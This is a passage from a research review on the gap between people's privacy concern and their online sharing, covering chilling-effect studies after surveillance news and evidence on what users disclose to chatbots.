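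Later work has put more weight on trust. *Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy*, a preprint, combines 79 studies from 2016 to 2025 with 51,086 respondents. People who trusted more were the most likely to use social networks and to disclose things about themselves there. People who were more concerned about privacy, and those who felt more in control of it, were more likely to take steps to protect it. Survey questions about trust may therefore predict how much people will share better than questions about concern. But this evidence is correlational, and people may come to trust a service because they have used it for years without trouble.

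Researchers have studied the causes of privacy concern more than its effects. *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns* (Luu and Harrison, 2026) covers 305 papers and identifies 24 proposed causes but only seven proposed consequences.

### The same people on different occasions

All these correlations compare different people, so they can't show what happens when one person becomes more worried. Worried people may share little for some other reason, such as age or a small circle of friends. To learn more about the effect of a privacy scandal, we would need to follow the same people over time and see whether they share less when their own concern rises (a within-person effect).

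Tobias Dienlin, Philipp Masur and Sabine Trepte looked for a link between privacy concern and sharing in Germany. They surveyed people three times, six months apart, from May 2014 to May 2015, and analysed answers from 1,403 internet users whose average age was 54. Respondents rated their privacy concern from 1 to 5. They also reported how often, from never (1) to daily (5), they disclosed ten kinds of information online, including their name, address, job, finances and health. Average concern was about 3.6 and average sharing about 2.1.

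The researchers split each answer into the person's average over the year and the departure from that average on that occasion. Suppose Anna's concern scores are 4, 4 and 4.6, and Ben's are 2, 2 and 2.6. Anna is always more worried than Ben, which is what the comparison between people measures. The comparison within each person measures changes such as the last one, when both were more worried than usual.

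People who were more concerned about privacy shared slightly less, with a between-person correlation of −0.09. Someone one standard deviation more concerned than average would score only about a twentieth of a point lower on the five-point sharing scale. People also shared slightly less when they were more concerned than usual, with a within-person correlation of −0.10.

That is better evidence for an effect of concern than a single survey can provide, because lasting differences between people can't explain it, but it doesn't establish causation. Identity theft might make a person both more worried and less willing to share, or closing several accounts might prompt someone to think about privacy. The researchers also tested whether a change in concern predicted sharing six months later and found essentially no relationship (0.01), so any effect was either over by then or too small to detect.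 The sharing figures were also self-reported, and few people could accurately recall how often they gave out their phone number last month.

People's views on sharing particular information were far more closely related to their reported sharing than their general privacy concern was. The researchers asked whether it was sensible to disclose each of the same ten items. The answers correlated with reported sharing at 0.66 between people and 0.15 within people. Part of the difference from general concern may come from the questionnaire, since people who have just said it is foolish to post their address may hesitate to admit that they do it.

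### Impatience or a reasonable trade

One explanation for why stated privacy concern, if sincere, makes so little difference to what people share is present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards extra weight over anything that comes later. A common model of this bias multiplies every future cost and benefit by a number below 1.

Some people give future benefits and harms half the weight of immediate ones. Such a person might be asked whether they would share some information a month from now, when sharing would bring an immediate benefit of 6 and a later harm of 10. Because both are still in the future, the benefit counts as 3 and the harm as 5, so the person sincerely says they would refuse. When the offer arrives a month later, the benefit is immediate and counts as 6, while the harm still counts as 5, so the person shares.

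This matches what Norberg's students did, and a free pizza is an immediate reward that should tempt an impatient person. It explains the Alipay results less well. Chen and colleagues measured self-control by comparing how readily people accepted seemingly addictive mini-programs, such as games and lotteries, with how readily they accepted others. The paradox was no stronger among people with weaker self-control, though this is a crude measure of impatience. The paradox was stronger among more educated users, which also counts against the idea that people share only because they don't understand the risks.

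Perhaps people make a reasonable trade, sharing when they expect the benefit to outweigh the loss of privacy. Researchers call this the privacy calculus. If it is right, worried people will share as much as others when they also have more to gain. Suppose one Alipay user rates the benefit of a service at 5 and the loss of privacy at 2, while a heavier user rates them at 8 and 5. Both gain 3 by agreeing to share, even though the second is much more worried.

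Using digital services a lot may partly cause privacy concern, and Chen and colleagues found some support for this. Very concerned users opened a given Alipay mini-program on 27% more days per month than unconcerned users did, and concern was more common among people who had been on Alipay longer. After a scandal in January 2018 over a pre-ticked box that signed people up for a credit-scoring service, heavy users were more likely than light users to cancel permissions. If heavy use does raise concern, the most worried people will often be among those who supply the most data.

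The privacy calculus can explain almost any choice after the fact, because we can infer from the choice itself whether the benefit or the risk must have been larger. The Alipay study partly avoids this problem by measuring use separately, but heavy use may reflect habit or a lack of alternatives as well as benefit. The MIT results are harder to reconcile with careful calculation, since moving a wallet up a list changes neither its benefits nor its risks.

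Drawing on an online field experiment, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) rejects the idea that people who care about privacy give it away for free. It attributes their seemingly inconsistent choices to structural uncertainty about risk. People who can't tell how likely harm is, or what form it would take, can't properly weigh it against the benefit of sharing, so their choices reveal little about how much they value privacy. This would also help explain why the MIT students were so easily swayed by irrelevant reassurance.

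### People who have given up

In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), Nora Draper and Joseph Turow argue that many people share their data because they think refusing would be pointless. In their account, these people want control over their data but have stopped believing they can get it. Draper and Turow hold companies partly responsible, citing practices such as using jargon and misleading labels that make privacy seem too hard to manage.

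Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy had earlier surveyed 1,506 American adults and classed 58% as resigned, meaning that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but accepted that they had little. Such people would report strong concern and then share as much as anyone else, which is the pattern the privacy paradox describes.

Chen and colleagues reject this explanation for Alipay because users turned down 26.5% of requests on average, and people who had given up wouldn't bother to refuse. That shows that not everyone had given up, but a large minority still could have. Someone may also refuse a game that asks for their phone number while feeling powerless against Alipay itself, which already has their payment history.

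In their survey, 64% of concerned users agreed that they had to share data in exchange for digital services despite their worries, compared with 55% of unconcerned users. The researchers treat this as evidence that people weigh the drawbacks of sharing against its benefits, but the question is ambiguous, because people who feel resigned would also agree that they have to share.

If a company improves its privacy protection, people who are making a trade should share more because their risk is lower. Resigned people may not react at all, because they don't believe the company's promise or never hear about the change. None of these studies measured how people responded to a real improvement, so we can't tell from them which group is larger.

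### General worries and particular choices

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), law professor Daniel Solove argues that there is no paradox. He says that studies of it compare people's general attitudes about how much privacy matters across their lives with decisions to share a particular piece of information with a particular recipient, given specific risks. Someone can value privacy highly and still give their email address to a bookshop.

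Answers in the Alipay survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. Asked about privacy in digital services generally, 93% of respondents said they were very concerned, but the figure fell to 46% for sharing with Alipay's mini-programs. Because answers to the general question hardly varied, they could explain little of the variation in the permissions people granted.

In *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they reviewed 119 studies of the privacy calculus published between 2018 and 2023. They checked whether each study's measures of cost and disclosure dealt with the same aspect of privacy. A mismatched study might ask about companies collecting data and then measure how openly people discuss their feelings. The measures were mismatched in 66% of the studies that found no significant link between cost and disclosure, compared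 with 32% of those that found one.

That comparison doesn't prove that mismatched questions caused the null results, because careful researchers may also use larger samples. But Peng and colleagues also cite Masur, who analysed data in many ways to see which decisions changed the result. How researchers measured concern accounted for about 55% of the variation in results. Questions close to the behaviour gave larger and more consistent effects than broad ones.

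Solove's argument works well for general surveys, and it explains why the German respondents' views on sharing each item predicted so much more than their overall concern. It works less well for Alipay. Chen and colleagues asked about mini-programs specifically, and concerned users still agreed to as many requests as other users. They conclude that Solove's criticism doesn't apply to their study, which goes a little too far, since a question about mini-programs in general still covers services as different as bicycle rental and legal advice. But people's answers did predict their refusal rates, and those who said they were very concerned were more likely to have cancelled a permission or changed a privacy setting. The survey question evidently measured something real, but it didn't predict how much people shared in total.

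### How poor measurement weakens a correlation

Even a well-chosen question gives an imperfect answer. People misread it, pick a number on a whim or forget what they did. Such random errors make a correlation look weaker than it really is, by an amount that the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

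Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between people. It ranges from 0, where all the variation is random error, to 1, where none of it is. Random error spreads the scores out but doesn't change how much concern and sharing vary together, which is called their covariance. A correlation divides the covariance by the spread of each measure, so random error makes the correlation weaker.

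Suppose the true correlation between privacy concern and sharing is 0.40, the survey of concern has a reliability of 0.8, and the measure of sharing has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would then be 0.40 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.25. Measurement error alone would reduce the correlation by more than a third, without anyone behaving inconsistently.

The formula can also estimate a true correlation from an observed one. If the studies that Baruh and colleagues pooled had these reliabilities, their correlation of −0.13 would imply a true one of about −0.21, which is still modest. A single choice, such as whether to enter a friend's real address, is probably an especially unreliable measure of someone's general caution, because it depends heavily on whether they were hungry or in a hurry.

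Random error can't account for everything, however. In the German study the reliabilities were about 0.95 for concern and 0.91 for sharing, so correcting for error only moves the correlation from −0.09 to −0.10. Random error can shrink a negative correlation towards zero, but it can't by itself make it positive. If worried Alipay users really did give more permissions, there must be another cause, such as their greater use of the app.

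The formula also doesn't account for errors that aren't random. If everyone underreports sharing in the same way, the answers may look perfectly reliable and still be wrong. Errors in the two measures can also be correlated, for instance when people adjust their answers to appear consistent, which may make the observed correlation too strong.

Small samples are a separate problem. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte calculated that a study needs 762 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.13. The median study in the 2017 meta-analysis had 300. By the usual statistical test, a study of that size would miss that correlation almost four times in ten. Many of the researchers who found "no relationship" and declared a paradox may have had too few participants to detect a correlation this small.

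### What a survey can forecast about chatbot data

If a poll found that far more people were worried about privacy than a year ago, nobody could use this evidence to forecast how many conversations a chatbot company would lose. Concern is only weakly related to how much people share, and the German study found no sign that a rise in concern predicts less sharing six months later. The people who became worried might also be heavy users who still supply more data than anyone else.

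Surveys of privacy concern should predict who takes protective steps somewhat better than they predict what people share. Baruh and colleagues found that worried people took more of these steps, and very concerned Alipay users were more likely to cancel permissions. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is turning off the setting that lets chats be used for training. Concern probably matters more here than it did on Alipay, because an Alipay user who refuses loses the service, whereas a ChatGPT user can turn off training and keep chatting. A strong need for the product therefore gives them little reason to leave the setting on. But concern can't affect the choice of someone who has never heard of the setting.

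Typing to a chatbot is more like the exchange on Alipay, because people share information to get a service. A person who wants useful advice about a rash or a debt has to describe it, and someone worried about privacy may still describe an urgent problem in full. But Alipay users could only accept or refuse a fixed request, while chatbot users can leave out an embarrassing fact and still get an answer. Experiments on disclosure to chatbots can test whether worried people withhold such facts more directly than surveys of general concern can.

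A poll about a named chatbot would predict sharing better, especially if it asked about particular information, such as which medication people take, and whether they trust the company with it. People might still share more than they said they would, as the students in Norberg's study did, so the poll would probably predict which topics people hold back more accurately than how much they hold back.

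Measuring sharing by topic matters because a weak overall relationship between privacy concern and sharing can hide a strong one for sensitive information. The German study's main measure of sharing combined finances and health with names, email addresses and jobs. A man who gives out his email address every day but never mentions his depression would have a fairly ordinary score. If he used a chatbot the same way, the company would receive plenty of text from him but nothing about his depression.

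## What people stop doing when they learn they are watched

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech, searching or disclosure because someone may be watching. Surveys of privacy concern measure a fairly settled attitude, whereas research on chilling effects looks at what people stop doing after an event such as a leak or a change of policy. The evidence comes from web traffic before and after big news stories, and from experiments that remind only some participants of surveillance.

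### How being watched might change behaviour

*The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) explains step by step how "dataveillance", the automatic, continuous and untargeted collection and analysis of the traces people leave online, can lead them to hold back. In one example, a graduate student wanted to comment on Twitter about a 2020 US order on work visas but kept quiet for fear of harming an upcoming visa renewal.

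In one model, something reminds a person that companies or governments record what people do online, such as a news report or an advertisement that seems too well targeted. The person feels more watched and thinks a post or search is more likely to have bad consequences. Posting or searching then seems like a worse idea, so they intend to do less of it. The effect depends on their belief that they are being watched, whether or not that belief is correct.

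Trust would presumably reduce the harm people expect from being watched. A user who trusts a chatbot company may know that it stores every word and still expect no harm.

Büchi and colleagues also suggest how small effects could build up. After each scandal people hold back sharply, then recover, but not completely:

new baseline = old baseline − the sum of what people never resumed after each scandal

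One hypothesis is that users' candor never fully recovers after a scandal, so small losses add up, though the evidence for incomplete recovery is thin. Suppose the users of a service write 100 candid messages a day. A scandal cuts that to 85, and it later recovers to 98. After five such scandals the level is 90, although none of them seemed to do much lasting harm.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney offers a different explanation in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a 2025 book. He argues that people who feel threatened tend to do what they think others would do or expect, often without noticing, because fitting in is safer. Observation, uncertainty about the rules, personal threats and the power of whoever is watching all strengthen this tendency. Penney thinks lawyers define chilling effects too narrowly when they describe them as silence caused by fear of punishment.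 On his view, surveillance produces conventional speech as well as silence.

If people avoid a topic, a company may notice that its logs contain few conversations about it. But a man who isn't sure he wants children might ask a chatbot how to prepare for fatherhood because that seems the normal question, and his log would look complete. Penney's theory is harder to test, though, because it also allows for extreme speech when a person's group expects it. Almost any change could fit the theory unless researchers establish beforehand what the group expects.

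### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed mass surveillance programs, including PRISM, which drew on data from Google, Facebook and other internet companies. The leaks gave researchers a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changed what people knew at a particular moment.

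Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The topics, which are legal to read about, came from a list of terrorism-related keywords used by the US Department of Homeland Security and included dirty bombs and suicide attacks.

The study is the source of two quite different figures, a fall of about 20% and a fall of over 30%. The first compares averages. The articles had 2,775,709 views in an average month before the leaks and 2,249,095 afterwards, which is 19% fewer. The second comes from an interrupted time series, a method that fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

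views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the leaks

"After" is 0 before the leaks and 1 from then on, so c is the sudden change in views and d is the change in monthly growth. Penney estimated c at −995,085, a drop of about a third of the total views for May 2013.

Both figures can be right because views had been rising. Suppose views climb from 100 to 120 before a leak, averaging 110, then drop to 84 and slowly rise to 92, averaging 88. The sudden fall from 120 to 84 is 30%, while the fall in the average from 110 to 88 is 20%.

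Views of the article on Hamas spiked during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, so Penney repeated the analysis without that article. The table gives the main results.

| What Penney measured | Fall in views |
|---|---|
| Average month, all 48 articles | 19% |
| Sudden fall, all 48 articles | 34% |
| Sudden fall, without the Hamas article | 24% |
| Sudden fall, the 30 articles rated most sensitive (outliers removed) | 26% |
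| Sudden fall, all of English Wikipedia | 15% |
| Sudden fall, articles on security agencies (outliers removed) | 19%, not statistically significant |
| Sudden fall, articles on infrastructure | 2%, not statistically significant |

Traffic to Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month, so neither well-known figure is a good estimate of the chilling effect. Subtracting the overall decline leaves roughly 10 percentage points.

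Even those 10 points are uncertain. Traffic to articles about security agencies, which Penney expected to raise few worries, fell by 19%, only 7 points less than traffic to the sensitive ones. The gap was much wider when Penney corrected for the similarity between one month's traffic and the next, with falls of 25% for the sensitive articles and 7% for the security ones. Penney relies largely on one fall being statistically significant and the other not, which is weaker evidence than a test of the difference between them.

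*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised Penney's careful statistics but pointed out that the data covered only desktop visits, while readers were gradually moving to phones. That move can't easily explain a sudden drop in one month, but it could explain a lower average and a slow decline afterwards.

Leaving out phone traffic would most weaken the claim that the effect lasted. Without the Hamas article, monthly growth of 41,421 views turned into a monthly loss of 26,092, which Penney read as a long-term and possibly permanent chilling effect. Penney contrasted this with Wikipedia's total traffic, which kept growing, but described that total as covering all platforms. If the total included phones and the article counts didn't, the total could have grown while the article counts fell, even if nobody was avoiding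 the articles out of fear.

### Google searches in eleven countries

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, compares Google searches before and after the 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance. Marthews and Tucker asked raters whether each of 282 search terms would get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend, then tracked searches for those terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Wittes (2014) published Tucker's summary of an early version of the paper in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

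Americans' searches for terms that might get them in trouble with the government fell by about 5%. Tucker had expected no effect, while Marthews, who ran an advocacy group, had thought there might be one. When a news report claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the claim a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change.

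The result from abroad is more relevant to chatbots. Google users in the other ten countries also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder". An intelligence agency has little reason to care about those searches, so news of one kind of surveillance seems to have made people more careful about unrelated private matters.

Some of the missing searches may have moved to other search engines. Büchi and colleagues cite a study by Rosso and others that found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to profile its users, rose directly after the leaks and stayed higher. People who switch still get answers, but the company they left loses their data just as it would if they had stopped searching.

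### When Google changed its privacy policy

Snowden's leaks were about government surveillance. The closest parallel to a chatbot company changing its rules is Google's move on March 1, 2012, to combine each user's data across its services. Google could then link a person's searches to their email and video history.

Cooper (2017), in *Anonymity & Autonomy*, tested whether people responded by searching less for sensitive things. James Cooper, a law professor at George Mason University, compared terms such as "HIV" and "bankruptcy" with ordinary ones such as "weather", using a method called difference-in-differences:

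effect = (change in sensitive searches) − (change in ordinary searches)

If a popularity score for sensitive searches falls from 50 to 48 while the score for ordinary ones rises from 60 to 61, the estimated effect is −3 points. This assumes that the score for sensitive searches would otherwise have risen by 1 point too.

Cooper's 2017 estimate was a 5–10% fall when comparing one or three months before and after the change, but no measurable fall over six months. In the version published in 2023, the fall was 3–7% and lasted one to two months. Health searches fell most. People in states with many privacy laws reacted no differently from people in other states.

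People had a chance to hear about the policy, since the major newspapers covered it and a privacy group sued the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to make it act against Google. Yet in a talk transcribed by the FTC (2017), Cooper noted that Google's share of the search market rose very slightly at the time. Users who disliked the policy evidently didn't leave in large numbers.

The evidence for even this brief dip is weak in places. In the raw averages, the gap between sensitive and ordinary searches shrank after the change, and the dip appeared only once Cooper adjusted for week, state and search term. Cooper also ran the analysis for 2011 and 2013, when Google had made no such change. There was no effect in 2013, as expected, but there was one in 2011, so a seasonal pattern may account for part of the result. Google's public data also show only each term's relative popularity, not the number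 of searches.

In the working paper *Anonymity, Autonomy, and the Collection of Personal Data*, Cooper concluded that the policy did consumers little harm and didn't warrant regulation. One suggested reason searches recovered is that asking Google about an embarrassing problem is still more private than asking a person. The same could be true of a chatbot. Cooper received no funding for the study but belongs to a centre whose many donors include Google.

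### A randomized test in Switzerland

In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) randomly chose who read about surveillance and when. This avoided a problem with natural experiments, which can't rule out the effects of other events in the same month.

The study recruited German-speaking internet users in Switzerland and analysed the answers of 827 of them. Every three days for six weeks, participants received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, 19 in all. Each time, they had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned data collection. For example, the ordinary version of an article on abortion bans in US states described a new ban, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used against them. Participants thought the study was about online news.

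After each article they answered three kinds of question:

- **Opinions:** how comfortable they would feel sharing their view of the topic online, from 1 to 5. The surveillance version lowered the answer by 0.17 points.
- **Searching:** whether they felt comfortable looking up sensitive information on the topic and, if so, to paste in a link to what they found. The odds that they did so fell by 13%.
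- **Disclosure:** a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19, which they could decline to answer. The odds of answering fell by 23%.

The last two effects sound larger than they are because they are stated as changes in odds. A 13% fall in the odds of doing the search would lower a 70% chance to about 67%. The other effect would lower a 90% chance of answering a personal question to about 87%.

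These are within-person effects, so age or temperament can't explain them. A feeling of being watched may not explain them either, because the surveillance articles raised that feeling by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale but lowered comfort with sharing opinions by four times as much. Perhaps the articles made the topic itself seem riskier. A woman who has just read that period-tracking data could be used against her has a specific reason to keep quiet about abortion, whatever she thinks about surveillance in general.

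The researchers also tested whether participants who happened to receive more surveillance articles were less comfortable overall. They found this for searching but not for opinions or disclosure. Most participants received about the same share of surveillance articles, so the results for opinions and disclosure are weak evidence that the effect wears off before the next article. For opinions, the estimated difference between someone who always saw surveillance articles and someone who never did was −0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to +0.1. That range includes both no lasting effect and one larger than the immediate effect.

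Other signs of a build-up were mixed. Between the first prompt and the last, comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points, more than a single surveillance article lowered it, but willingness to answer personal questions fell.

The effect also varied between people. For voicing opinions, Festic and colleagues estimate that most individual effects lay between −0.50 and +0.17, so a minority probably became *more* willing to speak. The researchers suggest that some people push back when they sense a threat to their freedom. Women, older people and those with less education were less comfortable voicing opinions and searching to begin with, but the study found no clear evidence that the articles affected them more.

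In focus groups afterwards, some participants said they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university running it. If so, the experiment understates how much people hold back when watched by organizations they trust less. However, the researchers had just shown participants their own results, which may have influenced what they said.

### Refusing to answer in Kazakhstan

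*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an experiment in Kazakhstan, where people have more to fear. The government monitors social media, and in January 2022 the authorities arrested thousands of people and killed hundreds during mass protests. In November 2023, David Karpa surveyed 5,025 people there and reminded some of them that the government might be able to see what they did online.

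Everyone then answered three sensitive questions, on protests, on helping Russia avoid sanctions and on the invasion of Ukraine, along with a harmless one about working long hours. The reminder raised the share choosing "prefer not to answer" on the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points, from about 31%, so Karpa lost roughly one in twenty of the answers that would otherwise have come in. It had no effect on the harmless question. A third group read a reassurance about encryption instead and answered much as if it had read nothing.

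The change came mainly from the question on protests and from people who followed foreign media. Their refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. Karpa attributes this to better-informed people knowing which opinions are dangerous. But people who used only domestic media already refused more often, so there may have been fewer of them left who could start refusing.

After the reminder, fewer people answered the question about the invasion of Ukraine. The share calling the invasion unjustified fell by about 4 points, while the share calling it justified rose by about 1. Among those who answered, approval therefore rose from 37% to 40%. The overall effect on that question was only borderline significant, so the exact shift may be due to chance. Still, it illustrates how a small drop in willingness to answer can change the apparent balance of opinion as well as the number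 of answers.

### Studies that found little or nothing

Several studies found no chilling effect where one seemed likely. Festic and colleagues summarize an experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) on 500 mostly female Austrian students, some of whom learned facts about data collection while others learned how to protect themselves. Neither lesson significantly changed what the students did, and those who learned the facts reported a weaker chilling effect over time.

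This is compatible with the Swiss experiment. A lesson on how data collection works may make it seem more manageable, while a story about a woman whose app could incriminate her describes a danger. If that explanation is right, a chatbot company could describe its practices plainly without scaring many people off. But the students were a narrow group, and finding no effect doesn't prove there was none.

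Laws have had mixed effects too. Maaß and colleagues, also in the Swiss team's summary, examined over 7 million comments on Facebook pages to study Germany's 2018 law against online hate speech. The share of deleted comments rose slightly, but the study found no sign in the number or tone of comments of the self-censorship many people had expected. In Hong Kong, Mak and colleagues found no direct chill on political expression after the national security law. The government's opponents feared the law more, protected their privacy more, and were more politically active on Facebook.

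### What people report and what they do

People report far larger reactions to being watched than researchers observe. After the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles, 42% of over 2,200 American social media users surveyed said they had changed their behaviour on Facebook, and 25% said they had censored their own posts, according to Penney's book. In a Swiss survey of 1,202 internet users by Büchi and colleagues, 45% agreed that they sometimes kept opinions to themselves online because the traces they left could harm them, and 20% said they avoided searching for certain topics for the same reason.

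These figures need not contradict the small effects measured elsewhere, because the survey measured how many people ever held back, while web traffic reflects how often they did. If 25% of Facebook users held back one post in ten, the number of posts would fall by only 2.5%.

Survey wording can also inflate estimates of how much people hold back because they are watched. The Swiss items included the motive, asking people whether they agreed that they stayed quiet *because* of data traces. Someone who never posts opinions because they find online arguments tedious might still agree, since the stated reason sounds sensible.

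The experiments come closer to measuring behaviour. Comfort with sharing an opinion is still only a feeling about an imaginary post. Pasting in a link and refusing a question are actions, but participants were responding to researchers, not to a company. The studies of page views, searches and Facebook comments recorded what people did when nobody was asking them anything, but they provide the weakest evidence that surveillance was the cause.

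### Why a threat can matter when concern does not

These results seem to conflict with the weak link between privacy concern and sharing. If worried people share nearly as much as others, it is odd that a single news article would make anyone hold back.

Part of the answer is that the two kinds of study compare different things. Suppose a woman who is always fairly worried about privacy looks up her symptoms most evenings because she needs to know what is wrong with her. One evening she reads that an insurer has bought search records, and she closes the browser without searching. She would get the same concern score on a survey that day as on any other, so the score can't explain why she stopped. She stopped because the danger was more on her mind that evening and more closely matched what she was about to type.

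The model from Büchi and colleagues predicts that a general worry about being watched stays in the background most of the time, while a reminder brings a particular harm to mind just as someone decides whether to write. Alipay's scandal over a pre-ticked box is an example. When the news broke, even heavy users of the app cancelled permissions.

The effects are also closer in size than they look. The Swiss result for opinions converts roughly to a within-person correlation of about −0.08, close to the −0.10 in the German survey. Researchers who study chilling effects tend to stress that such an effect exists, while those who study the privacy paradox tend to stress that it is small.

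Topic explains some of the remaining difference, because the traffic studies and experiments look at subjects where people can easily imagine harm, such as terrorism, abortion or illness, rather than at everything people share online.

### What a scandal might cost a chatbot company

Cooper's study is the most useful starting point for an estimate, because Google was changing how it used data it already held. Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's conversations are about sensitive matters, and an unpopular policy cuts those by 5% for two months. Over a year the company would lose about 0.8% of its sensitive conversations and less than 0.1% of all its conversations, a drop it might not notice.

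This estimate borrows an effect from web searches in 2012 and could easily be too low, since a chat reveals much more than a search and people may expect more harm from exposure. It could also be too high, since a chatbot may be the only place where someone feels able to ask. The larger uncertainty is whether people fully resume candid conversations after a scandal, and none of these studies followed people long enough to find out. If each scandal permanently removed even 2% of candid conversations, the combined loss from ten scandals would matter far more than any single temporary dip.

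OpenAI could investigate this with its own records. It could compare the change in health and relationship questions after the news about Project Lily in September 2026 with the change in questions about cooking or spreadsheets. Outsiders can't make this comparison because OpenAI's conversation logs are private, unlike Wikipedia's published counts of how often people read each article.

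## What users tell chatbots and what they leave out

Some chatbot users have given researchers copies of their conversations. These are the closest evidence of ordinary behaviour, though they contain only what people typed. Experiments can also show what people held back, because the researchers know what each participant could have shared. Surveys are the weakest evidence, since people have to remember what they did or guess what they would do.

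### Chats that users handed over

The best-known public collection of chatbot conversations, WildChat, contains about a million. Its creators offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, without an account, to anyone who agreed to let them collect and share the chats. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,000 of the English conversations. Software flagged a name, organization or other possible identifier in over 70% of them. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that such software would miss, like sexual preferences or drug use.

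The 70% figure is a poor measure of candor. Many of the names appeared in stories and may have been invented, and the software sometimes mistook code for web addresses. Users probably included some real details without thinking. About half of the translation requests contained an identifier, presumably because users pasted whole emails or documents.

WildChat's way of recruiting people could bias the results in either direction. Some users may have held back because they knew strangers could read their chats, and the most private people presumably didn't use it at all. But Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that other users may have chosen WildChat to hide their activity from OpenAI, for instance to write erotic stories without risking a ban.

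Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries to request their chat histories from OpenAI and donate them. The users had mostly written these chats without expecting researchers to read them. About 35% of the conversations contained personal data. Health was the most common topic, and about half of the health conversations contained personal data. So did more than half of those about job searches or drafting emails, tasks that are hard to get help with anonymously.

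Early in the period, 60–70% of these participants disclosed personal data. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share climbed above 90%. Karnam and colleagues suggest that people were coming to trust ChatGPT more, but heavier use could produce the same rise. If the figure counts anyone who disclosed something at least once in a month, as it seems to, it depends on how many messages people sent:

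chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Across the whole dataset, 22% of messages contained personal data. If each message independently had that chance, someone who sends five messages a month would have a 71% chance of disclosing something that month, and someone who sends ten would have a 92% chance. Real disclosures come in clusters, so the true numbers would differ, but people can go from disclosing nothing to disclosing something just by sending more messages, without becoming any more open.

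Zaman and Garimella (2026) provide a better test of whether users open up with experience in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They analysed 1.24 million messages from paid donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and a model detected personal information in 34.5% of the messages. On average, the first half of a person's history contained 52% of their disclosures, so these users were about as open at the start as later on. This doesn't fit well with the idea that users disclose more as they gradually come to trust a chatbot.

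The amount of sensitive material found in the logs depends heavily on what researchers count. In Zaman and Garimella's data, only about 1.3% of messages revealed something about the user's physical health. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which covers 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same four countries, reports personal health information in about 21% of them. A conversation has more chances to include such a detail than a single message. The 21% also includes conversations in which people gave their age, gender or job when asking about health or fitness, details that are far less revealing than a diagnosis.

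Donated logs probably make users look more open than they are. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for a complete chat history, and people who accept that offer are unlikely to be among the most private. They also accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded anyone who had tried ChatGPT and left because they didn't trust it. Donated histories presumably lack chats that users had already deleted, which may have been the most sensitive ones.

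### Experiments in which people could hold back

In *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) designed chatbots to be more or less human-like and recorded what 222 people actually disclosed to them. Privacy concern could reduce disclosure, but it had less effect when the information was highly sensitive. Trust in the chatbot did not necessarily lead people to disclose more.

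The result for sensitive information is surprising because concern should matter most there. Perhaps even relaxed people hesitate over a very sensitive question, which narrows the gap between them and worried people. Or people with a serious problem may want help badly enough to set their worries aside.

The more important result here, on trust, matches Norberg's student experiment rather than the social-network surveys, which linked trust to disclosure. The study could still have missed a modest effect, since a simple test on 222 people would miss a true correlation of 0.13 about half the time. Zhang and Zhu measured trust in the chatbot, which may differ from trust in the company that stores the chat.

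Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) examined people's reasons more closely in a much smaller study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*. They watched ten computer science students think aloud while using a copy of ChatGPT. The students summarized emails, searched contracts and drafted messages, using documents that contained names, addresses and Social Security numbers. The students did not know that the study was about privacy.

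In the first session, eight of the ten participants showed no sign of considering privacy and shared most of the sensitive details. One removed a few of these details at first but soon stopped. Another hardly used the chatbot. None of the ten opened the privacy settings.

In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of sensitive information. It listed the details, offered to remove or disguise them, and provided shortcuts to the settings for training and memory. Three students disguised everything the panel had flagged, and five disguised some of it. Four opted out of training. Only one student looked for sensitive details the panel had missed, such as bank account numbers, although four others noticed them or suspected they were there.

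The panel both told students that their message contained private information and made that information easy to remove. One student said they wouldn't normally bother, but that the panel made it a matter of clicking. The two sessions also always ran in the same order, so some students may have guessed what the researchers wanted. And the documents weren't really the students' own, so they were probably more careless than they would be with their own bank details.

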